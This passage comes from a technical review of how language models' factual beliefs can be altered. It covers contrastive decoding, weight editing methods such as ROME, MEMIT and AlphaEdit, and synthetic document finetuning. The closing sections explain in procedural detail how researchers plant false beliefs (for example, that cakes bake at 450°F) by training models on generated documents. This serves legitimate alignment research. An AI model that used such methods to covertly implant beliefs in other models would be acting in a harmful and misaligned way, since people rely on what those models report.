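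It is harder to tell whether the document has overridden a belief. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticises the usual benchmarks for labelling questions as conflicts without checking what the model believes. One benchmark replaces the correct name in a passage with another and tests whether the model follows the passage. If the model never learned the correct name, the passage has added information without overriding a belief.

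### Reported gains

The original DoLa tests used four LLaMA models, now old, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA's open questions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model.

For the 33-billion-parameter model, this share rose from 31.7 to 49.1 per cent even though the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 per cent. Without DoLa, the model answered "I have no comment" to 38 per cent of the questions, and DoLa reduced this to 8 per cent. For example, the model originally gave this answer to a question about the effects of red shoes. With DoLa, it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the grader marked as false.

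Contrasting the same model with LLaMA 7B had the opposite effect. Its output was "no comment" on 63 per cent of the questions, and its share of truthful answers rose to 81.5 per cent. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the "no comment" replies increased because the prompt suggested them and the larger model is better at following instructions. The subtraction amplified a difference between the models that had little to do with knowledge.

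Yu and colleagues tested a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on TruthfulQA and two sets of factual questions. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Greedy decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: truthful | 88.9 | 79.1 | 92.8 |
| TruthfulQA: truthful and informative | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
| TriviaQA: correct | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
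| Natural Questions: correct | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |

PruneCD more than doubled the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. The share of truthful answers also rose, so many empty replies must have become informative true ones. In those cases, the model said something true that it would not otherwise have said. But Yu and colleagues chose which layers to skip by measuring the effect on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, so they partly fitted the method to this benchmark.

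The trivia results are a better test of whether the method recovers specific facts, and there it gained about half a point, or one more correct answer in 200 questions. That is close to the result in Roy and colleagues' experiments, where steering did not improve trivia scores.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*. Their method favours tokens whose probability rises sharply in the late layers. For Llama 2 7B Chat, it raised the share of truthful and informative answers from 39.4 to 61.2 per cent, but improved the multiple-choice scores by less than one point. In their test on expert passages, where the model has to pick the factually correct continuation, DoLa lowered accuracy from 65 to 48 per cent. They suggest that such passages require outside knowledge, and that these methods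 can only amplify knowledge the model already has.

### What multiple-choice scores measure

Some studies do report large gains on multiple-choice questions, which TruthfulQA scores in three ways. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer gets a higher probability than every false one. MC2 is the share of total probability assigned to true answers, and MC3 is the average share of true answers that outrank every false one.

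Guo and colleagues' DHI averaged 53.2 on the three scores. Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 40.1 with greedy decoding and 41.1 with DoLa, and even the 70-billion-parameter version reached only 42.2. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) modifies DoLa by using the model's attention patterns to choose the earlier layer. LLaMA 7B's MC2 score was 40.4 without contrast, 56.5 with DoLa and 62.8 with the best of the paper's three variants. For Mistral 7B, the best variant barely beat DoLa, 56.4 to 56.3.

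The multiple-choice scores can also move in opposite directions. When Zheng and Li (2026) tested DoLa on Qwen3-8B in *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models*, the MC1 score rose from 28 to 88 while the MC2 score fell from 81 to 17. They interpret this as the method specialising too narrowly in certain factual cues. I suspect the subtraction distorted the probabilities that both scores depend on. If the model had recalled many more facts, we would expect both scores to rise.

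Zheng and Li's other tests gave mixed results too. Contrasting Qwen3-8B with the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B made it better at following instructions but lowered its score on a coding benchmark from 63 to 54 per cent. The largest models in any of these experiments have 65 to 70 billion parameters and date from 2023, and Qwen3-8B is far smaller than today's leading models, so it is not known how well the method would work on those.

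### Contrast or cutoff?

Some of the gains may not come from the contrast. Yu and colleagues found that DoLa's early-layer predictions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct spread probability almost evenly across the vocabulary. On 1,000 trivia prompts, the entropy of these predictions, which measures how even the spread is, averaged 11.75, close to the maximum for that vocabulary. The full model's predictions averaged 1.37. On average, the early layer's top 25 tokens and the full model's top 25 had fewer than one token in common.

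Subtracting a flat prediction does nothing. If the weaker prediction gives each of $n$ tokens the probability $1/n$, then

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{strong}}(x) + \log n,$$

and the softmax cancels the constant $\log n$. Only the cutoff still has an effect, and even that matters only when the program draws tokens at random, because the most probable token always passes.

He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, separated the two by testing the cutoff on its own. Here are the percentages of TriviaQA questions answered correctly:

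| Model | No change | Cutoff alone | DoLa with early layers | DoLa with late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.1 | 44.1 | 41.9 | 33.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.3 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 53.1 |

The cutoff alone beat DoLa on all three models. He and colleagues' method, which extrapolates the trend in the logits beyond the last layer, also did no better than the cutoff on this test. The cutoff only stops the program from occasionally drawing an unlikely token when a better one was available, so it doesn't reveal any hidden fact.

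Researchers have examined this problem most closely in models that describe images, where contrastive decoding is a popular way to stop the models mentioning objects that aren't there. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) found that the cutoff alone did about as well as the full methods. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three models with contrasts that blurred the image with noise, added a misleading instruction or removed the most useful parts of the image. On captions, none of the contrastive methods they scored beat greedy decoding for any of the three models.

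They also tested whether the contrast singled out errors. With the noise method on one model, LLaVA 1.5 7B, the subtraction raised the scores of 66.5 per cent of the non-existent objects that the model mentioned. Replacing the contrast with random numbers of similar size reduced the share of captions that mentioned a non-existent object from 57.2 per cent to 51.4 per cent.

Bendre and colleagues' explanation applies to contrastive decoding in general. A probe could still detect from the weakened run whether an object was in the image, often nearly as well as from the normal run. Subtracting one run's predictions from the other's largely cancels the information they share, so the difference contains little information about which objects are real. A weaker prediction helps only if it lacks the relevant knowledge but is otherwise similar to the stronger one.

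The evidence from images doesn't transfer directly to stored facts, because in the image tests the truth is in the picture, not in the weights. The cutoff can't explain PruneCD's gains on TruthfulQA either, since Yu and colleagues compared PruneCD with greedy decoding, which the cutoff can't improve. The contrast probably makes some models more likely to give a substantive answer, but there is much less evidence that it helps them produce the right name or date.

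### Errors that a model makes confidently

A related technique shows which tokens this kind of arithmetic can change. *Logit Grafting*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, takes a small model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It adds the difference between their logits to those of a larger model:

$$z' = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{small, after}} - z_{\text{small, before}}).$$

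Applying a difference taken from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to an untuned 7-billion-parameter model closed 84 to 92 per cent of the accuracy gap between the larger model and its post-trained version on mathematics benchmarks. It changed only 4 to 13 per cent of the generated tokens, mostly where the larger model gave no token a clearly higher probability than the others.

The added difference changes the chosen token more easily when the model's probabilities are close. Suppose it favours the right token over the wrong one by 1 point. If the model gave the wrong token 55 per cent and the right one 45, the right one rises to 69 per cent and wins. If the model gave the wrong token 99 per cent, the right one rises only from 1 per cent to 2.7, and reversing the choice would take a difference of more than 4.6 points.

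Post-training seems to follow the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured how much reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, changed the probability of each token in mathematical solutions. The correlation between the model's uncertainty about a token and the size of the change was 0.95, and the less certain half of the tokens accounted for 99.8 per cent of the total change. A small model's logit difference is therefore unlikely to overturn a confident answer.

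Simhi and colleagues found that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. Neither contrastive decoding nor logit grafting is likely to correct many of these errors directly.

They might still do so indirectly, because changing one token can redirect everything that follows. A model may put nearly all its probability on "450" but then split it between stopping there and checking the answer. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues used a small reasoning model this way to get a larger model to reason at length, backtrack and check its own work. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, such reasoning often recovered facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

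## Does knowledge editing replace a belief or only an answer?

Unlike steering and contrastive decoding, knowledge editing changes a model's weights. The edited model usually gives the new answer, even if the question is slightly reworded. It is much less reliable at drawing the right conclusions from the new fact, and it may return to the old fact when it reasons at length.

### Writing a fact into one layer

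The best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), came out of an attempt to find where models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied a procedure called causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. They ran the model on 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", first normally and then with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which made the right answer less probable. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one activation from the normal run, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

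The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward networks contributed far more to this recovery than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

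ROME treats the second matrix of one such network, $W$, as a store of keys and values, in which the key $k$ represents the subject and the value $Wk$ represents what the model recalls about it. To make the key $k_*$ return a new value $v_*$, ROME changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect along directions that many other keys share. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The change is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which makes it "rank one", so it can only add some multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output.

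The key is an average of the layer's activations at the end of the subject's name, taken over several short texts. To find the value, ROME searches for a vector that, when substituted for the layer's output at that position, makes the model give the new answer. A second term in the search keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" roughly the same, so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model treats the Space Needle as.

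Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, the original answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing.

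Some edits also affected more than the edited sentence. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. But an edit works in only one direction. Editing the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris does not change what it says when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that answer requires a separate edit.

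### How far one edit reaches

The formula also gives the effect of an edit on any other key:

$$\hat Wk = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

$s(k)$ is the share of the change that key $k$ receives. For example, if keys have two coordinates, $C$ is the identity matrix, and the edit is at $k_* = (1,0)$, then $s(k)$ is the first coordinate of $k$.

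In the cake example, suppose the model's logit for 350°F is initially 2 points higher than its logit for 450°F on every prompt. At the edited key, the edit shifts this difference by 5 points in favour of 450°F, and the later layers pass the shift on unchanged.

| Prompt | Key | Share of the change | Lead of 450°F after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited sentence | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| A close rewording | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 2 |
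| A distant rewording | (0.3, 0.95) | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| A bakery's energy budget | (0, 1) | 0 | −2 |

The model now answers 450°F to the original question and the close rewording, but 350°F to the distant one. When it works out the bakery's budget, it still assumes ovens at 350°F. A prompt's answer switches only if the prompt receives more than 0.4 of the change.

Real keys have thousands of numbers, and later layers do much more than pass the change along, but the example shows why a model can repeat an edited fact without using it. The formula has no term for the fact's consequences, so the edit affects a consequence only if that consequence happens to have a similar key, or if the model recalls the edited subject while working out the answer.

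### Thousands of edits and the damage they do

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands at once with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the edited key to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT looks for the best compromise between the new facts and the old ones:

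$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys to edit, $R$ holds the differences between the wanted and current values, and $C_0$ represents the keys already in memory. In the example above, if $C_0$ were a quarter of the identity matrix, the edited key would receive 0.8 of the change and the close rewording would receive 0.64. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it edits six.

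When Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to add 10,000 true facts to GPT-J, the model correctly answered 96.7 per cent of the edited questions and 89.7 per cent of their rewordings. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. When they instead made 10,000 separate edits with ROME, the model correctly answered only 21 per cent of the edited questions, less than before any editing, and 0.9 per cent of the unrelated ones.

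Editing can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four editing methods on eight tasks, including mathematics, summarising and dialogue. A single edit with one method, Knowledge Neurons, reduced LLaMA 7B's scores to nearly zero on every task, although it changed less than 1 per cent of the weights. With ROME, scores fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated.

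Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to excessive changes in the weights. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20 per cent of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7 per cent of their original value, and after 15 edits that share had risen to 73 per cent. Keeping only the 40 per cent of each update with the largest relative changes preserved over 94 per cent of editing performance and did less harm to performance on most other tasks.

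Repeated edits also interfere with one another. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), GPT-J lost almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT, and both methods increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports that models fail to retain edited facts after thousands of edits.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent such interference by restricting the change to directions that a chosen set of other facts doesn't use. If the columns of $K_0$ are the keys of those facts, they construct a projection matrix $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$, so that

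$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The layer then returns the same values for those keys as before. In practice the protection is approximate, because they estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and ignore directions that these facts hardly use. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits, as percentages.

| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rewording | Similar subjects unaffected |
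|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit kept the model's scores on six general language tasks at their original level after 3,000 edits, while scores under the older methods approached zero after 2,000. Its advantage on edited facts depends on the model, since MEMIT reached 98.6 per cent on GPT-J. AlphaEdit still changed the model's answers about many similar subjects, presumably because the sample of protected facts didn't cover them.

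Protecting other facts is a problem if some of them should change. If the bakery's key, (0, 1), is in the protected set, AlphaEdit keeps the layer's output for it the same. The projection does this whether the fact is unrelated to the edit or a consequence that the edit has made outdated.

Protecting a key can also limit how far an edit carries over to rewordings. Suppose the protected key is (0.6, 0.8) instead. The only rank-one change with full effect at (1, 0) and none at the protected key gives a key $(a, b)$ a share $a - 0.75b$ of the edit. The close rewording at (0.8, 0.6) then receives 0.35 instead of 0.8, and the model goes back to answering 350°F. Such conflicts are much easier to avoid with thousands of dimensions, which may be why AlphaEdit did so well on rewordings.

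### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model also updates the facts that follow from an edit. It counts only successful edits, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit. The examples below are for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are percentages of correct answers from GPT-2 XL, averaged over three sets of edits.

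| What the test checks | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Two steps, starting from the edited subject | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Two steps, starting from another subject | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6 | 39.1 |

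The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that editing replaces a single fact. After the edit, the model got about 60 per cent of these other facts wrong, although it had known them before and the edit should have left them alone. ROME's design helps explain this, because the key represents the subject and not the question. A question about Prince's mother therefore retrieves the new value, just as a question about his siblings does.

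The two-step questions show a different weakness. When asked the profession of Prince's sibling, the model also retrieves the new value, but ROME optimized that value to make the model output "Nicholas Carminowe", not to help it retrieve Carminowe's profession. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, so the edit has an effect only if the model retrieves Prince as the founder before the edited layer.

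Models did much better when the test used another name for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for Prince. They got at least 86.8 per cent of these tests right in every setting. Averaged over all the tests, the editing methods scored between 38 and 66 per cent, depending on the model and the set of edits.

In the two-dimensional example, consequences stay as they were, but an edit to a language model often makes it lose the old conclusion without giving it the new one. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's wrong answers for each of three models, and only 20.5 to 27 per cent were the original answer. The rest were either replies such as "unknown" or other wrong or irrelevant answers.

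Cohen and colleagues found that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the model's weights. Their prompts began with "Imagine that", stated the fact and then asked the question. This beat ROME, a weight-editing method, by 29 points on average for LLaMA 7B and by more than 10 for GPT-NeoX 20B. With the fact in the prompt, the model can attend to it at every step of its answer. But "Imagine that" also asks the model to suppose the fact is true, so a good score doesn't mean that the model believes it.

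### When the old fact comes back

Most editing tests check whether the model produces the new answer word for word. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) asked models to judge whether statements of the edited facts were true or false. For example, after an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model had to judge the statement "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English." Every editing method did much worse on such questions, although they are about as hard as the usual ones. The edit may have taught the model to produce "English" after her name without changing what it takes to be true.

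A model can also accept the new fact while keeping the old one. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), models fine-tuned on an updated fact gave only the new answer, but judged both the old and new answers correct when asked to verify them. Ordinary fine-tuning is not a targeted edit, but a test of only which answer a model gives would miss the same problem in an edited model.

An edited model may recover its old fact by reasoning, as Calderon and colleagues' models did with other stored facts. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested edits on a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1. The edits could make the model produce the right next token, but its reasoning often led it back to outdated knowledge. Methods that edit the weights did worse on this model than on general-purpose ones.

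*CRANE* (2026) found related problems in reasoning models that take images as input. Some of these models reasoned about the contradiction between the edited fact and their existing knowledge instead of accepting the new fact. Fine-tuning and other methods that changed the weights enough for a fact to generalise also destroyed the format of the model's reasoning, while methods that made no deep change to the weights preserved the format but didn't get the fact to generalise.

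More realistic facts are also harder to edit. A news event rarely consists of just one subject, one relation and one object. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) tested edits that describe whole events on two ordinary models and one reasoning model. Most methods that modify the weights performed poorly even with a single event, and failed almost completely when the researchers made several edits in a row. Slocum and colleagues similarly found, in tests of belief depth, that AlphaEdit did not implant facts deeply.

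### Editing a layer that doesn't store the fact

An edit may cover up an old fact without removing it, which is one reason the fact can return. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME works best at the layers where causal tracing locates a fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then edited each one at several layers.

Tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME worked well at all the layers tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. Tracing was hardly more useful for choosing where to erase a fact.

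Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a fact equally well. Hase and colleagues later suggested that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit at one layer can override information from the others. Their finding therefore removes one reason for thinking that ROME rewrites the fact where the model stores it, though it doesn't show that ROME fails to change answers. Causal tracing did help identify the last token of the subject's name as a good position to edit.

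If this explanation is right, the original fact may still be in the weights after a successful edit. The model could then state that fact in response to a prompt that the edit affects less, or after it reasons at length about the subject from another angle. Hase and colleagues didn't test this directly, but it would fit the later results with reasoning models.

### What should change along with the fact?

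Some of these failures may come from the task rather than the method. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that a single sentence often doesn't determine which other beliefs should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from a third country. Similarly, if it learns that cakes bake at 450°F, it could conclude that cakes need less time in the oven than people think, or that most cookbooks are wrong.

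An editing method usually receives only a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in London," without any context. A person who heard this would want to know who said so, and whether someone had moved the tower or built a copy. It is also unclear whose belief the edit should change if, as some researchers think, a language model simulates many authors and has no single set of beliefs. An edit might then change one simulated author's view and leave the others unchanged.

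Hase and colleagues also point out that almost all tests of editing turn true answers into false ones, although the main practical aim of editing is to correct errors. Earlier work found that planting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistaken belief, so success on CounterFact may overstate how well these methods would fix a model that really believed cakes bake at 450°F.

The objection about open-ended consequences doesn't apply to every failure. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince must be Carminowe's sibling, and edited models often failed to make even that inference. To test consequences that are only probable, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right response. They trained a small, 83-million-parameter model on sentences about people and places in this world, where a person's education affects their likely occupation. They used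 a Bayesian calculation on the same data to find the probability each fact should have after an edit.

One edit changed a model's answer about which university Grace Stone Coates had attended. The model's answer about her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't. The model also didn't come to accept the edited sentence when the words "is true" followed it. Across all the edits that should have changed a second answer, like the one about occupation, the model learned the edited fact every time but got the second answer right in 1 per cent of cases.

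This is a clear failure, but the model was tiny and had never properly learned what words such as "and" and "not" mean. A larger model might do better. The editing method was also rank-one fine-tuning rather than ROME, although other researchers had found the two comparable.

### Attempts to make edits go deeper

Despite the problems with editing, Hase and colleagues think developers will need some way to update and control individual beliefs, and they want better definitions and tests for it. Later methods have addressed two of the problems: missing context and poor use of the new fact in reasoning.

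*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) supplies context by training the model on a story that contains the new fact. Replacing the stories with bare facts made the edits much less successful and the model much less able to apply them. The cause may be the reasoning examples used for training, which a teacher model wrote. When the teacher had only the bare fact, it sometimes wrote that it had to accept the user's claim even if this conflicted with the real world. The model trained on those examples then treated the fact as a temporary assumption for answering the question.

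*EngramEdit* (2026) stores new facts in a conditional memory, whose entries become active when they are relevant to the text. Its advantage over other methods lasted through 5,000 consecutive edits. The paper also reports results on 3,000 cases from MQuAKE, a set of questions that require several facts in sequence. The method was about as accurate as fine-tuning when the model answered without reasoning, but more accurate when the model reasoned step by step, even on questions that needed four facts.

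The two-dimensional example suggests why reasoning can help. A question about a bakery's energy budget has the key (0, 1), and the edit doesn't change the output for that key. But if the model first writes "The bakery makes cakes, and cakes bake at", its next prediction uses a key close to (1, 0), and the edit leads it to predict 450°F. The model can then use that figure in the rest of the calculation because it is now in the text. If the model wrote the old figure first, it would carry that one forward in the same way.

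## What does fine-tuning add that inference-time methods do not?

Fine-tuning can give a model a fact that its weights did not hold, because the training text changes the weights. A steering vector averaged over statements about whales and capitals provides no information about an oven temperature. But fine-tuning can also bring out knowledge the model already has, and the rise in accuracy can look the same in both cases.

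### How a fact gets from text into weights

During training, the model predicts each next token of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable. Suppose the text reads "Cakes bake at 450°F" and the model gives "450" a probability of 0.02. The gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is its probability minus one, or −0.98, so the update strongly raises the logit. It lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so "350", the most probable alternative, falls most.

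For a weight matrix that receives the input $k_i$ at position $i$, one training step makes the change

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i \delta_i k_i^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at that position. Each term is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, like a ROME edit. The difference is that nobody has to choose the key. Every position in every document contributes its own, in every matrix that the researcher trains.

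In the two-dimensional example from knowledge editing, the bakery's energy budget, at (0, 1), still assumed ovens at 350°F after an edit at the key (1, 0). Training on the bare sentence would have much the same result. If the training text also includes documents about bakeries that budget for ovens at 450°F, and these shift the logits by another 5 points at (0, 1), then a prompt with the key $(a, b)$ receives a shift of $5(a+b)$. 450°F now leads by 3 points for the original sentence, 5 for the close rewording, 4.25 for the distant one and 3 for the budget, so the model uses the new figure for all four prompts.

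### Documents instead of questions and answers

The simplest training set for a new fact is a list of questions with answers, but the model can reduce its loss on these just by learning what to say after that kind of question. Documents, by contrast, put the claim in contexts where it has consequences. Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with training on paraphrases of a single description and found that the variety of documents was an important factor in how far the claim generalised.

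Fine-tuning on documents can also change a model's values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one model on documents and another on an equivalent set of instructions and replies, to improve their reasoning about animal welfare. The model trained on documents scored 77 per cent on a benchmark, compared with 40 per cent for the other, and the effect of the documents also survived later fine-tuning better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles that the models should follow. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

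Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the SDF procedure that later studies follow:

1. The researchers write a "universe context", a detailed account of a world in which the claim is true. Theirs for cakes included frozen butter in the batter as well as an oven at 450°F.
2. They reduce this account to a set of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, develops several ideas for each type and drafts several documents from each idea.
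4. A model criticises and rewrites every draft to make it more realistic and consistent.
5. The target model trains on the finished documents as if they were more of its original training text.

The rewriting step at first seemed to make a drastic difference. In June 2025 the researchers found that, because of a bug, the model writing the drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly.

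Consistency therefore seems to matter a great deal. In one of their tests, the model reads both the true and the false account and decides which is more likely. Training on paraphrases of the universe context did about as well on this test as training on full documents. This is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' result on variety, because choosing between two accounts on the page is a different task from using a claim that nobody has mentioned.

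Fine-tuning on synthetic documents works for true claims too. The model learned about real events after its training cutoff roughly as well from synthetic documents as from real articles of the same total length.

Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary web pages into the training data and put a fixed tag before each document, without training the model to produce the tag. Both measures were meant to stop the model from bringing up the planted fact in unrelated conversations. They trained with LoRA, which freezes an original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices.

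### Facts that a model learns but does not use

In *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research report the opposite problem. Their models could recall a planted fact when asked but didn't use it in the tasks where it was supposed to matter, so the researchers dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages as well.

Writing documents closer to the task also helped. A general document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect on a model that is rewriting a TypeScript program. A document saying that TypeScript services need a particular kind of error handling to comply with European rules is more likely to work. In terms of the earlier example, the general document changes the output at keys that the programming task never produces. Putting the actual test prompts in front of the training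 documents worked best, but it made some models write like web pages and much less like assistants.

Generated documents can also be less varied than they seem. Højmark and Scheurer found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their data, and began giving the generating model random names and a list of things to avoid. However, with the total amount of training fixed, three passes over fewer documents often worked better than one pass over more.

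They also tried to strengthen a lightly trained fact at run time:

$$z' = z_{\text{SDF}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{SDF}} - z_{\text{base}}).$$

This is contrastive decoding, with the fine-tuned model's prediction as the stronger one and the original model's as the weaker. It can amplify a new fact because the fine-tuned model was trained on it. The amplification had some effect, but Højmark and Scheurer got nearly the same effect from a little more training, without running two models at once.

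### Measuring how much a model had to learn

Fine-tuning can draw out knowledge a model already has as well as add new knowledge. For example, honesty fine-tuning led censored Qwen3 models to state facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. We can't tell from accuracy which of these happened, because a model that has a capability but doesn't show it may start with the same score as one that lacks it, and training may bring both to the same final score.

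Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure how much information the model took from the training data. Before each training example, they record how improbable the model found the correct answer, in bits. An answer with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of one quarter costs 2. They add up these costs and subtract what the finished model would pay for the same number of new examples:

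$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on test questions.

In one toy case, a model already has several candidate rules and must identify which one applies. If there are four rules and each predicts a different answer to the first question, the correct answer takes 2 bits to encode and eliminates the other three rules. Every later answer takes 0 bits, so the excess description length stays at 2 bits however many examples follow.

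Another model might have to learn 100 unrelated facts, each with four equally likely answers. If it learns each fact the first time it comes up, it gains 2 bits from that example and none from repeats, for a total of 200 bits. When examples come up at random, covering all 100 facts takes about 519 of them on average. Both models start at 25 per cent accuracy and end at 100 per cent, but the one that learned 100 facts absorbed a hundred times as much information as the other.

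The measure counts only learning that carries over to the test. Suppose the model trained on each of the 100 facts once and was then tested on 100 unrelated facts. Encoding the training answers would again take 200 bits, but the finished model would still need 2 bits for each test answer, so the result would be zero even though the model had learned everything in the training set. Measuring a newly installed belief about an oven temperature would therefore require test questions about ovens. The result also depends on the training algorithm. Learning to phrase an answer in the required format can add bits unrelated to knowledge, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

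### Half-known facts are easier to learn

How fast a model learns a fact is another clue to whether the fact was already there. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the codes that a medical catalogue assigns to 800 terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They worded each fact in five ways and made 20 passes over the data. The model gave the right code for 2.8 per cent of the terms before training and 71.9 per cent afterwards.

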